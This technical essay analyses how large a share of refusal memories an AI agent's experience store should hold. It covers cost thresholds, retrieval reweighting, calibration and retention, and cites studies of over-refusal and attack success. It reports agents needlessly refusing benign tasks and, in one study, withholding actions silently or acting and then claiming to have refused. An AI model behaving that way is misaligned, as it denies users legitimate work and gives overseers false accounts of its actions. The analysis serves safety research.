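The obvious target for refusal cases is their share of the request stream, which is 1%. Reaching it would quadruple their share of the store, which would then accurately reflect the requests. Frequency gives no reason to go above 1%, so the argument for keeping more has to be that a harmful execution does more damage than a needless refusal.

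People who fine-tune models already choose the share of safety data in their training sets. The training runs in *FalseReject* (2025), a dataset meant to reduce needless refusals, used nine parts general data to one part safety data. That ratio came from earlier work, not from a count of how often users send risky requests.

### The cost of each mistake

Let p be the probability that refusing is the right response to a request. Let c be the cost of a needless refusal and L the cost of a harmful execution, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Refusing then has an expected cost of (1 − p)c, and carrying out the request has an expected cost of pL. Refusing is cheaper when

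pL > (1 − p)c, or p > c / (c + L)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this threshold for any set of costs. If a harmful execution is 50 times as bad as a needless refusal, the threshold is a 1/51 probability of harm, or about 2%, so the agent should refuse even a request that is 95% likely to be harmless. Elkan gives the example of a large credit card payment, which a bank can be right to block even if it is probably legitimate.

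The same rule can take the form of a change in the prior. With a stream share of s, Bayes' rule gives

p / (1 − p) = k · s / (1 − s)

where k is again the density ratio, which measures how much more common such a request is among refusal cases than among ordinary tasks. The agent should refuse when these odds exceed c/L. Multiplying both sides by L/c turns this into

k · (L/c) · s / (1 − s) > 1

If an agent's prior odds are multiplied by L/c, it can therefore make the right decisions by refusing whatever looks more likely harmful than not, without considering L and c again. With a 1% stream share and L = 50c, the odds go from 1:99 to 50:99, an effective share of about 34%. Elkan proves the equivalent result for training data. In this example, each of the 990 ordinary tasks in 1,000 requests would get a weight of 1/50, so together they would count as 19.8 tasks beside the 10 refusal cases.

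| L/c | Refuse when p exceeds | Effective share if the stream share is 1% | Effective share if the stream share is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9% | 9% | 1% |
| 50 | 2% | 34% | 5% |
| 100 | 1% | 50% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 91% | 50% |

An engineer's guess at L/c could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. When refusal cases are rare, the target is roughly s × L/c, so an error in L/c matters as much as an equally large error in the stream share, s. Mistaking a 0.1% stream share for 0.21% would raise the target from 5% to 9.5% at L = 50c, and doubling L would have about the same effect. Labeling thousands of requests to get a precise stream share makes little sense if the cost ratio is a guess.

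The ratio L/c also varies between requests. In Elkan's credit card example, blocking a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 in customer annoyance, and blocking a fraudulent one is worth $20. Approving a legitimate payment of x dollars earns 0.02x, while approving a fraudulent one loses x. The costs in the rule are the differences between blocking and approving, so c = 20 + 0.02x and L = 20 + x. The ratio is 1.5 for a $10 payment and 25.5 for a $1,000 payment, and it approaches 50 for very large ones. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) notes that a classifier can handle this variation by using a different threshold for each record. The share of refusal cases in a store can't be adjusted this way because it is the same for every request.

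### Memory or a threshold

Elkan advises against rebalancing in most cases because it has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision-tree classifiers. The paper instead recommends training on the data as they are and applying the cost-based threshold to the resulting probabilities. For the office agent, this would mean leaving the store unchanged and using a separate detector to identify which requests to stop.

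The detector from the earlier examples flags 90% of refusal cases and 2% of ordinary tasks. If refusal cases make up 1% of the stream, a flagged request has a 31% chance of being one, and an unflagged request has a 0.1% chance. With a threshold of 2%, the agent should refuse the flagged requests and carry out the rest. Out of 1,000 requests, it would needlessly refuse about 20 and carry out about one that is harmful. The total loss would be about 70c, compared with 500c for carrying out every request and 990c for refusing every request.

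The same decision is best for any cost ratio between 2.2 and about 970. An engineer who tried to encode those ratios in memory would get targets from 2% to 91%. A detector with finer scores would be more sensitive to the cost ratio, but only for requests scoring near the threshold.

A threshold is also easier to change. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) compares thresholds with reweighting, resampling and changes to the base rate, and points out that if costs are built into training, the classifier has to be retrained whenever they change. An agent's store would need to be rebalanced instead.

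Using both methods counts the costs twice. If an agent's probabilities already reflect a 34% prior and the engineer also applies the 2% threshold, the effective cost ratio is 50 × 50 = 2,500. That is above 970, so the agent would refuse every request, even the unflagged ones. A milder version of this could happen with a language model whose training has already made it cautious.

The agent can also ask a manager instead of acting or refusing. Suppose the manager always gives the right answer, and the loss from asking is a tenth of the loss from a needless refusal. With L = 50c, asking is better than carrying out the request if p is above 0.2%, and better than refusing if p is below 90%. The office agent should then ask about its flagged requests instead of refusing them. The definition of a refusal case ignores this difference in loss because it puts refusing and asking in one class.

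### Does an agent treat its memories as a prior?

A 34% target makes sense only if the agent uses the share of refusals among its memories as the prior probability that the next request should be refused. This behavior is unproven for open-ended tasks.

The closest supporting evidence comes from *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025), which compared language models' predictions with Bayes' rule after a series of coin flips. The models often started with biased expectations but then updated roughly as the rule requires. They also relied more on the flips than on an explicit statement of the coin's bias. If agents behave similarly, telling an agent that its memory over-represents refusals may do little to correct for the excess.

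*BayesBench* (2026) found larger errors. In runs of 100 flips, the models' predictions usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones frequently moved towards 0% or 100% when the evidence did not justify it. A large model might therefore overreact to a moderate share of refusals. Real requests are also more complicated than coin flips, because memories differ in content and the retriever picks them for their similarity to the request. Language models can favour the most common label among their examples without estimating the prior correctly.

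A perfect Bayesian would not treat the share of refusals in memory as the chance that the next case calls for refusal. The benchmark's reference prediction after h heads in t flips is (1 + h)/(2 + t), which assumes no initial opinion about the coin. Applied to memories, this formula gives a 40% chance of a refusal case after one refusal in three entries, and 20% after none. If the agent instead starts with an expectation of 1%, held as firmly as if it had seen 100 earlier cases, the chances are 1.9% and 1.0%. The effect of a refusal memory therefore depends on how firmly training has fixed the model's expectations, which none of these experiments measured for refusals.

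Three entries are also too few to represent a 34% share reliably. Suppose a request resembles refusal cases and ordinary tasks equally, so the retriever in effect draws from the store at random. About 26% of prompts would then contain two or three refusal memories, and an agent that followed the majority would refuse those requests. An agent that knew the prior was 34% would refuse none of them, because 34% is less than half. Most ordinary requests presumably resemble refusal cases less than this, so the actual refusal rate would be lower.

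### The mixed-memory experiment

The main evidence on refusal memories in an agent's own store comes from an experiment by Zhao and colleagues. They varied whether the memories of 50 harmful tasks recorded only refusals, only successful executions, or a mix of the two, and compared these stores with one built from benign tasks alone. They interleaved the harmful tasks with benign ones and excluded the harmful tasks from the later safety tests. They ran the experiment with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B.

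With execution-only memories, attack success rose as the store grew. On the household tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-32B eventually carried out more harmful requests than with memories of benign tasks alone. Refusal-only memories gave the lowest attack success for all three models tested on household tasks, and Qwen3-14B's rate was especially stable. For GPT-4o, both refusal-only and mixed memories prevented most of the rise.

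Both of these stores also lowered GPT-4o's success on benign tasks. In the household tests, the mixed store kept attack success below the execution-only level and reduced task completion less than the refusal-only store did. The trade-off went in the same direction for all four models, so it is unlikely to be specific to one of them. Its size is less clear because Zhao and colleagues report these conditions in graphs and descriptions, without percentages.

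Refusal cases were common. The web agents had 106 benign tasks and 50 harmful ones, so 32% of their tasks were harmful. The household agents had 269 benign tasks and 50 harmful ones, so their share was 16%. The shares of stored entries could differ, because ReasoningBank can store up to three entries per task. If every refusal produced one entry and every benign task produced three, refusals would make up 14% of the web store and 6% of the household store. If every refusal produced three entries and every benign task produced one, the shares would be 59% and 36%.

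The 32% figure happens to be close to the 34% target from the cost rule, so the web experiment suggests that an agent near that target becomes safer but completes fewer benign tasks. It provides little evidence on whether raising the share from 0.25% to 1%, or from 1% to 5%, would help.

Zhao and colleagues also did not vary the share of harmful tasks within an environment. Comparing the web and household tests does not isolate the effect of that share, because the tasks and safety tests also differ. Comparing the refusal-only and mixed stores does not isolate it either, because the mixed store has both fewer refusals and some harmful executions, and either difference could have raised attack success. The experiment therefore shows a trade-off but not how it changes with the share, which an engineer would need to know to choose one.

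### Needless refusals and failed attempts

Over-refusal may not explain all of the lower success on benign tasks. A retrieved refusal takes the place of a routine that might have helped, so an agent could try just as many tasks and fail more of them. A control with irrelevant entries in place of the refusals would help separate the two effects.

The success rate can also understate over-refusal. Suppose an agent completes 50 of 100 benign tasks before it gets refusal memories and 44 afterwards. It may have refused 12 tasks, half of which it would have failed anyway, or it may have refused none and failed six more. These cases need different fixes, because the first agent has become too cautious and the second has lost useful advice. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, says that any test of a defence that restricts memory needs a matched measure of usefulness. For refusal memories,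 that measure should count refusals separately from failures.

One way to count refusals is to give the agent a separate refusal action. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) added a tool that ends the task with a stated reason, along with an optional safety check before each step. The log then records refusals separately from failed attempts. On AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs harmful tasks with similar benign ones, GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused nothing before the change. Afterwards they refused more than 90% of the harmful tasks, but also 19% and 24% of the benign ones. On a second benchmark, they still completed 93% and 99% of the benign tasks. Needless refusals are easy to miss if the benign test tasks do not resemble harmful ones.

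Agents can also refuse in plain text. Detecting this usually requires a judge to read the reply, and the judge's instructions affect which replies count as refusals. The judge prompt in *VoiceAgentBench* (2025) excludes replies that cite missing information or technical problems, which keeps some failures out of the count. But it includes empty replies, so an agent that crashed and returned nothing would count as refusing.

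*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts refusals by whether they cite harm, missing tools, both or neither. With the paper's standard prompt, Qwen3-8B's replies cited only harm on 84% of harmful requests, and both harm and missing tools on another 12%. Sorting refusals of benign requests the same way would show whether refusal memories had made an agent more cautious or whether it lacked a tool.

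*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a judge with a record of the agent's actions. It contains 263 pairs of tasks in which the agent should act on one version and refuse or ask a question on the other. The versions differ in a single detail, such as a missing tool or conflicting information. An agent that refuses everything gets no pairs right, and neither does one that never refuses. If the task is to change something, such as sending an email, the agent passes the refusal version only if it both withholds the action and either says it is refusing or asks a question. Tasks that only ask for information have no action to check, so the result depends on the judge alone.

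In 17.8% of the runs where the agent should have refused or asked, it withheld the action without saying so. In another 2.6%, it acted and then claimed to have refused. If the agent silently withheld an action on a benign task, a judge looking for refusals would miss it, and the run would count as an ordinary failure in the success rate.

The results also suggest that no single target share will suit every model. Across 17 models, the agents passed an average of 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should hold back. Gemini 3 Flash scored 91.7% on acting and 43.6% on holding back, so it might benefit from more refusal memories. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 76.5% and 79.0%, and extra refusal memories could easily make it fail more tasks than they helped it pass. Liu and colleagues did not test experience stores, but running their pairs with and without refusal memories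 would measure both effects.

### How many needless refusals is one prevented harm worth?

The cost rule also gives a way to judge a measured trade-off. Suppose that adding refusal memories lowers the attack success rate by ΔA and raises the over-refusal rate by ΔR. At a stream share of s, the change is worthwhile if

L/c > (1 − s)/s × ΔR/ΔA

Suppose the loss from a successful attack is 50 times the loss from refusing an ordinary request (L = 50c). If attacks make up 1% of the stream, a one-point rise in over-refusal offsets the benefit of about a two-point fall in attack success. If they make up 0.1%, it offsets about a 20-point fall. A small rise in over-refusal can outweigh a large fall in attack success because ordinary requests are so much more common.

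No published study reports both how many refusal cases an agent kept in its own store and how many fewer tasks it completed as a result. The closest figures come from *Membrane* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tested guard models placed in front of an agent. A guard whose memories paired each blocking rule with harmless exceptions refused 7% to 14% of benign AgentHarm tasks, while two guards whose memories lacked this pairing refused 27% to 53%.

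Choi and colleagues then let the paired memory grow while the guard handled a type of attack that was new to it. The false-refusal rate rose in 11 of 12 test streams. In the six agent streams, the share of harmful tasks that got through fell by an average of 23.5 points, and the false-refusal rate rose by an average of 7.5.

The table applies the rule to these averages and to Agarwal and colleagues' refusal tool. It counts every harmful task the agent did not refuse as carried out, which probably overstates the harm prevented.

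| Change | Fall in harmful tasks not refused | Rise in needless refusals | L/c needed, 1% stream share | L/c needed, 0.1% stream share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing guard memory | 23.5 points | 7.5 points | 31 | 320 |
| Safety check and refusal tool, GPT-4o | about 90 points | 19 points | 21 | 210 |
| Safety check and refusal tool, GPT-5 | about 90 points | 24 points | 26 | 270 |

At L = 50c, all three changes are worthwhile if 1% of requests are refusal cases, but none are if only 0.1% are. However, AgentHarm's benign tasks deliberately resemble its harmful ones. If only a tenth of an office agent's ordinary tasks resembled harmful ones, and the agent never refused the rest, the required ratios of L to c would be about ten times lower. Estimating these ratios for a real agent therefore requires benign test tasks that match its normal work.

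Results from steering, which changes a model's internal activations as it runs, suggest that more refusal data is not always better. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that refusals of harmful and benign prompts rose together as the steering got stronger. The gap between the two rates was widest at intermediate strengths and then closed. The share of refusal cases in memory might follow a similar curve, in which case the best share would be somewhere in the middle.

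Fine-tuning results are less consistent. *DataRx* (2026) varied the proportion of safety examples mixed into mathematics training data. Safer models generally refused more harmless prompts, but adding safety examples sometimes made models less safe. Attacks succeeded more often as the proportion of examples from the BeaverTails dataset rose. Some of that dataset's supposedly safe answers are not refusals. One answer to a question about slipping an insect into someone's food begins with an explanation of how to get a friend to eat something new. Cases stored as refusals pose the same problem if the agent actually complied.

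The mix of examples can also matter more than the number. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on 2,400 safety examples. Averaged across their tests, the resulting model gave unsafe answers to 2.3% of harmful prompts and refused 52% of harmless prompts that looked sensitive. Using about 19,000 examples from the same source barely changed either rate. A different set of 2,400, half of them harmless prompts of this kind, lowered needless refusals to 28% but raised unsafe answers to 4.4%. Whether that is an improvement again depends on L/c and the stream share.

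Measuring such a curve for an agent's memory would require more benign tasks than the existing experiments used. Detecting a rise in over-refusal from 2% to 5% with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes about 590 benign tasks for each share of refusal cases, if the tests are independent. Giving the agent the same tasks at every share would reduce that number.

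## Reweighting memories at retrieval

An engineer can apply a chosen target share without adding or deleting entries. The retriever already gives each entry a similarity score, so the engineer can multiply the scores of refusal memories by a weight above 1. The change takes effect immediately and is easy to undo. However, a weight that would be correct in a training loss affects a ranking differently and is usually far too strong there.

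### Averages and rankings

In training, importance weights enter an average. If example i has class yᵢ and loss ℓᵢ, the weighted loss over n examples is

(1/n) Σᵢ w(yᵢ) ℓᵢ

where w(y) is the importance weight of class y. The weights from the first example, 10 for refusal cases and 0.91 for ordinary tasks, raise refusal cases from 1% to 10% of the total weight. A slightly larger weight moves the average slightly.

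A retriever sorts the entries by weighted score and puts the top k in the prompt, rather than computing an average. The weights have no effect after that, so a refusal memory that needed a weight of 10 to be selected reads the same in the prompt as one that needed no weighting.

Suppose the office agent receives a harmful request and retrieves three entries. Its closest execution memories score 0.82, 0.80 and 0.79, and its closest refusal memory scores 0.60.

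| Weight on the refusal memory | Weighted score | Rank | Retrieved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 4th | No |
| 1.3 | 0.78 | 4th | No |
| 1.4 | 0.84 | 1st | Yes |
| 11 (the ratio of 10 to 0.91) | 6.6 | 1st | Yes |

A weight of 1.3 does not change the ranking. The refusal memory ranks third at a weight of 1.32 and first at 1.37.

The weight also applies to benign requests. Suppose the agent gets an unfamiliar but harmless task, and its best execution memory scores only 0.70. With a weight of 1.4, any refusal memory that scores above 0.50 now outranks it. A refusal memory that scores 0.60, for example, is raised to 0.84. Reweighting is therefore most likely to cause trouble on new kinds of ordinary work, where no execution memory is a close match.

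With the training weights, refusal memories would outrank more similar execution memories almost everywhere. The weight ratio is 11, so a refusal memory needs a similarity of only 0.075 to outrank an execution memory at 0.82.

The right weight also depends on the scale of the scores. Subtracting 0.5 from all four scores in the example leaves their order unchanged, but the refusal memory then needs a weight above 3.2, rather than 1.37, to come first. A weight tuned for one embedding model may be useless with another.

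A retriever can make the weights act as shares again by drawing entries at random from the neighbours of a request, with probabilities proportional to their weights. This is a form of resampling, which Byrd and Lipton (2018) describe in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* as one of two standard uses of importance weights, alongside weighting the examples. The salary-file request from the earlier example had 20 refusal cases and 99 ordinary tasks nearby. Weights of 10 and 0.91 would raise the chance of drawing a refusal case from 17% to 69%, the same as in a store with 10% refusal cases. However, random draws sometimes miss the best match, and the same request can produce different prompts on different days.

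### Stores that become training data

If a team later fine-tunes a model on its store, the weights do enter the loss, but their effect can fade. Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with class weights from 1:256 to 256:1. The weights mattered early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, networks with very different weights assigned about the same share of test images to each class. A network that can fit every training example doesn't have to trade errors on one class against errors on the other, which is the trade-off the weights influence.

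*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of this fading. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for very large models, a broad family of reweighting methods produces models close to those from unweighted training.

Fine-tuning usually stops long before that point. People typically fine-tune BERT, an early language model, for three or four passes, but under extreme weights its predictions took more than 100 passes to settle. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) also reports that the benefit comes early in training. So weights would probably affect a short fine-tuning run, but how much would depend on when it stops. Changing the number of examples is more dependable. When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class, the predictions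 shifted clearly towards the other, and weighting the loss did not undo the shift. An engineer could therefore leave out some execution memories before fine-tuning.

### Majority label bias

Getting a refusal memory into the prompt helps only if the model responds to it. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) gave an early reason to expect that it would. It found that GPT-3 favoured the most common answer among the examples in its prompt, a tendency the paper called majority label bias. On questions of fact, a small version of GPT-3 repeated one of its four example answers 50.2% of the time, although doing so was correct for only 24.7% of the questions.

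The order of the examples mattered too. When three positive film reviews came before one negative review, the model called nearly 90% of new reviews negative. For an agent, where refusal memories appear in the prompt might therefore matter as much as whether they outnumber the others. The highest-scoring entry could come first or last, depending on how the engineer builds the prompt.

Later results differ on how strong the bias is. *Investigating the Learning Behaviour of In-context Learning* (2023) found that unbalanced labels hurt prompted models less than they hurt models trained on the same examples. In the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), the bias was smaller in larger and instruction-tuned models. But *BiasICL* (2025) found that the rate of positive predictions by models that read medical images rose nearly linearly with the number of positive examples in the prompt.

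The bias also appears in models from 2026. *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four language models could judge if individual steps in a chain of reasoning were correct. The prompts contained 128 to 1,024 earlier labeled steps, of which 66% to 95% were correct. The models' balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on correct and incorrect steps, was 59.9%, compared with the 50% they would have scored by always answering "correct".

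Mo and colleagues then gave the same histories, with each step converted to an embedding, to a separate predictor designed for tabular data, which scored 74.4%. On one task, Qwen3.5-27B caught 42 of 104 incorrect steps when prompted, while the predictor caught 93 using embeddings from that same model. The history contained enough information to find most of the errors, but the prompted model used it poorly. An agent's refusal memories might also be more useful as input to a separate classifier than as text in the prompt, though Mo and colleagues did not test refusals.

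The bias may also work in only one direction. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) gave a model four graded examples and had it accept or reject answers to questions about videos. When three of the examples were acceptances, the model accepted 86.0% of the answers in one test, while human annotators accepted 56.5%. When only one was an acceptance, the model accepted 58.0%, almost the same as the annotators. The pattern was the same on a second dataset.

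If agents behave like this judge, a prompt full of execution memories would make them too willing to act, and a prompt with many refusals would do little harm to benign work. That would favor reweighting, but Ahmad and colleagues used only one set of examples for each kind of imbalance, and the set with three acceptances also had a different mix of question types. Agents also completed fewer benign tasks in the mixed-memory experiment, which suggests that refusal memories do harm their benign work.

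### Correcting the answer instead of the prompt

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues proposed a correction called contextual calibration, which leaves the examples alone and adjusts the model's answer. It estimates the bias by replacing the test input with text that has no content, such as "N/A". In one prompt, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% chance of being a positive review. The method divides each answer's probability by the probability it received for the empty input:

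score(y) = P(y | x, C) / P(y | "N/A", C)

Here C is the set of examples in the prompt. In this case the model classifies a review as positive only if the uncorrected probability of "positive" exceeds 61.8%, instead of 50%. The correction raised the accuracy of GPT-2 and GPT-3 by up to 30 percentage points.

Dividing in this way treats all answers as equally likely before the model reads the input, which is wrong for refusals. Suppose an agent's memories lead it to give the input "N/A" a 5% chance of needing a refusal. Contextual calibration would make the agent refuse any request to which it gives a chance above 5%. An engineer could instead multiply the divided scores by each answer's target share. With the 34% refusal share from the earlier cost rule, the refusal threshold would be about 9%, and with the plain stream share of 1% it would be about 84%.

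*Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) found a bias that "N/A" does not reveal. In a hate-speech detection task, the model GPT-J showed no bias towards "hate" or "neutral" when given random English words, but it gave "hate" a probability of 95% when given random words from the tweets being classified. Fei and colleagues therefore estimate the bias from random words in the task's own texts. On three tweet datasets, with eight examples in the prompt, this raised GPT-J's macro-F1 from 50.8% to 64.2%, while correcting with "N/A" lowered it to 48.4%. Macro-F1 combines missed cases and false alarms and gives every class equal weight.

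*Beyond Performance* (Reif and Schwartz, 2024) tested ten models on 279 tasks. Contextual calibration gave little or no gain and made the bias considerably worse in instruction-tuned models. The version based on random task words helped in many settings but mostly failed for instruction-tuned models given eight or more examples.

Retrieval adds a further problem, because each request brings its own examples and therefore its own bias. In *TriCalRAG*, Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026) had two models decide whether excerpts from computer logs showed a fault, as half of them did. Patel and colleagues counted a set-up as badly unbalanced if the model reported faults in fewer than 15% or more than 85% of cases. None of the eight set-ups with three similar, labelled incidents in the prompt was badly unbalanced, but contextual calibration made two of them so. A later method, which estimates the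 bias from the average prediction over a batch, made none of these eight worse, but it did not reduce the number of badly unbalanced set-ups among the study's 24.

It is unclear what to calibrate for an agent that acts over many steps. A classifier chooses from a short list of answers, but an agent can word a refusal in many ways and may refuse only after opening several files. For free-text outputs, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues corrected only the first token (roughly, the first word), because in their tasks it nearly determined the rest of the answer. But an agent's first words may begin a plan that could end in refusal or in going ahead with the task. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) extends calibration to labels of several tokens, but it still needs a list of possible labels.

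There is also no neutral request for measuring an agent's bias. An agent whose whole task is "N/A" should ask what the user wants, and asking belongs to the same class as refusing, so the test would count a correct response as bias towards refusal. A random string of words from office requests, such as "salary password transfer invoice", could look suspicious and prompt a refusal too.

Small biases can also compound over the steps of a task. If an agent has ten chances to stop during a harmful task and continues 90% of the time at each one, it finishes 35% of such tasks. If its memories raise that rate from 90% to 95%, it finishes 60%. To correct this at the output, an engineer would have to measure the bias at every step, using the prompt the agent has at that point.

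A simpler arrangement is to have the agent give a one-word decision (act, refuse or ask) before it starts. Calibration could work on that word, but it would not cover dangers the agent discovers later.

### Class weights and conditional bias

The research closest to reweighting an experience store is *Exploring Imbalanced Annotations for Effective In-Context Learning*, by Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025). They selected prompt examples from labelled collections in which some classes were rare. The four main tasks were rating product and business reviews and sorting news stories and questions by topic. They tried six selection methods, mostly with OPT-6.7B, a language model from 2022, and tested on equal numbers of items from each class.

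One of their experiments isolates dilution. In the question dataset, they kept 50 examples of each rare class and increased the common classes from 50 examples to as many as 5,000. They did the same with the other three datasets, and average accuracy fell. Since they removed no rare examples, the added common ones must have crowded the rare ones out of the prompts. This supports the idea that dilution can do harm through retrieval, at least in classification.

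Standard remedies helped little. The table shows average accuracy (%) on the four tasks when the largest class was 100 times the size of the smallest.

| Collection and correction | 8 examples in the prompt | 16 examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced, no correction | 56.39 | 58.21 |
| 100 to 1, no correction | 45.10 | 46.74 |
| 100 to 1, oversampling | 46.30 | not given |
| 100 to 1, stratified selection | 42.46 | not given |
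| 100 to 1, Gao and colleagues' method | 50.79 | 52.16 |

Oversampling copies the rare examples until they are as numerous as the common ones. The copies add little information, and they can fill several places in a prompt with the same text. Mo and colleagues saw a similar limit with their predictor, which scored 60.3% with 16 labelled records, 64.8% when each of those records appeared eight times, and 80.7% with 128 different records. Stratified selection takes the same number of examples from each class, so it includes examples that have little to do with the item at hand.

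Gao and colleagues explain these failures by splitting the importance weight into two parts. Let P_c be the distribution in the collection and P_t the distribution in the test data. Then

P_t(x, y) / P_c(x, y) = w + β

w = P_t(y) / P_c(y)

β = w · (P_t(x | y) / P_c(x | y) − 1)

The class weight w corrects how common each class is. The conditional bias β corrects for differences in content within a class and is zero if the label-shift assumption holds.

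In an agent's store, β is unlikely to be zero, because refusal memories cover only the harmful requests the agent recognised. Suppose 90 of 100 refusal memories concern blatant requests and 10 concern borderline ones, while harmful requests in the stream are half blatant and half borderline. The correct weighting would multiply the weight of each borderline memory by 5 and each blatant one by 0.56, on top of any class weight.

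To estimate β, Gao and colleagues set aside a balanced subset of 100 labelled examples. They choose a value of β for each class, multiply every similarity score in the remaining collection by w + β, retrieve examples for the 100 items, and count the model's errors. Bayesian optimisation uses the results so far to pick the next values to try. After about 30 rounds, they keep the values that gave the fewest errors and use them for all test items.

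This procedure in effect finds a better class weight by trial and error, rather than estimating the β in the formula. That β varies from example to example and averages to zero within each class, because an excess of some items in a class means a shortage of others. (This assumes that the collection contains every type of item in the test data.) A single number per class cannot represent this variation. It raises or lowers the whole class, so it would promote blatant and borderline refusals equally and leave their order unchanged. One of the paper's checks fits this reading, since accuracy was similar when the plain class frequency, which favours the common classes, replaced w.

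The search is necessary because the initial class weights are so extreme. For a class with n entries in a collection of N, the formula is

w = (1 − α) / (1 − αⁿ), with α = (N − 1) / N

For a store with 100 refusal memories and 9,900 execution memories, the weights are about 0.01005 and 0.00016, a 63-fold difference. A refusal memory with a similarity of 0.013 would outrank an execution memory at 0.82. Almost every prompt would therefore contain only refusal memories, selected by similarity. To lower the ratio to 1.4, which was enough in the first example, β would have to reduce the refusal memories' class weight by about 98%.

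On a dataset of emotions in short texts, class weights alone lowered macro-F1 from about 32% to 30%, while the full method raised it to 37%.

On average, the method recovered about half of the accuracy lost to imbalance. With 16 examples, accuracy rose by 11.3 points on news topics but only 2.0 on business reviews. When the examples were otherwise random, the method recovered the entire loss. With nearest-neighbour selection, which most resembles an agent's retriever, it raised accuracy from 48.7% to 52.8%, compared with 59.9% for a balanced collection.

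Before the method was applied, imbalance hurt newer models less. On the two topic datasets, a 100-to-1 imbalance lowered OPT-6.7B's score by 14.4 points and Gemini 2.0 Flash's by 6.9. The method recovered 7.8 and 4.8 of those points, respectively.

Gao and colleagues also compared their method with output calibration on news topic classification. With a balanced collection, calibration lowered accuracy from 84.5% to between 75.7% and 79.6%, while their method left it nearly unchanged. Examples similar to the test item often share its class, so an uneven mix of labels in the prompt can be useful evidence, which calibration removes. With a class imbalance of 100 to 1, however, calibration with random task words scored 75.6%, slightly above the 75.3% for their method.

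### An agent's requests are not balanced

The main tests had equal numbers of items from each class, so a method could gain a lot of accuracy by doing better on the rare classes and slightly worse on the common ones. For an agent, almost all requests are ordinary tasks. If 1% of requests are refusal cases, counting errors on a balanced subset treats a harmful execution as 99 times as bad as a needless refusal. If 0.1% are, the factor is 999.

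Suppose the agent refuses 50% of harmful requests and 2% of benign ones without reweighting, and 90% and 20% with it. On a balanced subset, reweighting raises accuracy from 74% to 85%. The table gives the total loss over 1,000 requests if refusing a benign request has a loss of c and carrying out a harmful one has a loss of 50c.

| Stream share | Without reweighting | With reweighting |
|---|---|---|
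| 1% | 270c | 248c |
| 0.1% | 45c | 205c |

Reweighting is slightly better at 1% but makes the loss more than four times as large at 0.1%. The balanced subset gives the same 85% in both cases. The engineer can keep that subset but should weight the two kinds of error by the loss each causes and by the stream share, which must be estimated separately.

Gao and colleagues ran one test with unbalanced test data. At a 100-to-1 imbalance, their method raised macro-F1 on the two topic datasets from 45.4% to 53.9%. This is encouraging, but macro-F1 counts each class equally, so the result does not show how many items from common classes the method got wrong.

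The search would also require an agent to complete 3,000 runs (30 rounds of 100 requests), half of them on harmful requests that need a safe test environment. With 50 refusal cases in the subset, a refusal rate of 80% has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points, so the best of the 30 rounds may have scored highest by chance. The store would also need more than 50 refusal cases to supply a subset of 50 per class, but the office agent had 10 after its first 1,000 requests.

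The result would not last either, because the store keeps growing. If the store held the same 100 refusal memories but 99,900 execution memories instead of 9,900, the ratio of the class weights would rise from 63 to 632. Every refusal memory would then get ten times the relative boost, even for requests whose nearest neighbours had not changed. An engineer would have to repeat the search or fix the weights by hand.

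### Retrieving from a second index

Nejjar, Ahmed and Fink (2024), in *IM-Context*, predict numbers, such as a person's age from a photograph, when some values are rare in the data. They build a second collection in which common values have few examples and rare values have many, then retrieve neighbours of each new item from both collections instead of multiplying scores. Their approach outperformed models trained specifically for such data, especially on rare values.

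Retrieving more entries can increase a model's error. If the model averages the k values it retrieves, part of its error comes from noise and shrinks as k grows, while the rest depends on how far the average lies from the truth. More entries help with common values, but for rare values the error first falls and then rises, because the additional entries come from the common range. An agent with only three relevant refusal memories could fill a three-entry prompt with them, but they would make up at most 30% of a ten-entry prompt.

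The office agent could retrieve two entries from its full store and one from a small index of 100 refusal memories and 100 randomly chosen execution memories. If the full store has 9,900 execution memories, each has about a 1% chance of being in the index. The three execution memories that scored 0.82, 0.80 and 0.79 would probably all be missing, so the refusal memory at 0.60 would have a good chance of being retrieved. A benign request would still get its two best matches from the full store. The scale of the scores would not matter, because no score is multiplied by anything. This method uses up one place in the prompt, so it would not work with ReasoningBank's default of a single retrieved experience.

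## Reserving space for rare cases

A retriever can promote a refusal memory only if the system has kept it. In a store with a size limit, ordinary deletion rules can remove a rare class by chance, or because no recent task has used it. Stratified retention prevents this by giving each class its own space. The algorithms come from continual learning, where a network repeatedly trains on a small buffer of stored examples. They don't help a store without a limit, such as ReasoningBank's, because new entries never displace old ones.

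### Reservoir sampling and its variants

Reservoir sampling keeps a random sample of a stream of unknown length. A system with m slots stores the first m entries. After that, it stores the n-th entry with probability m/n and overwrites a stored entry picked at random. After n entries, each one has the same m/n chance of being in the store, regardless of its age.

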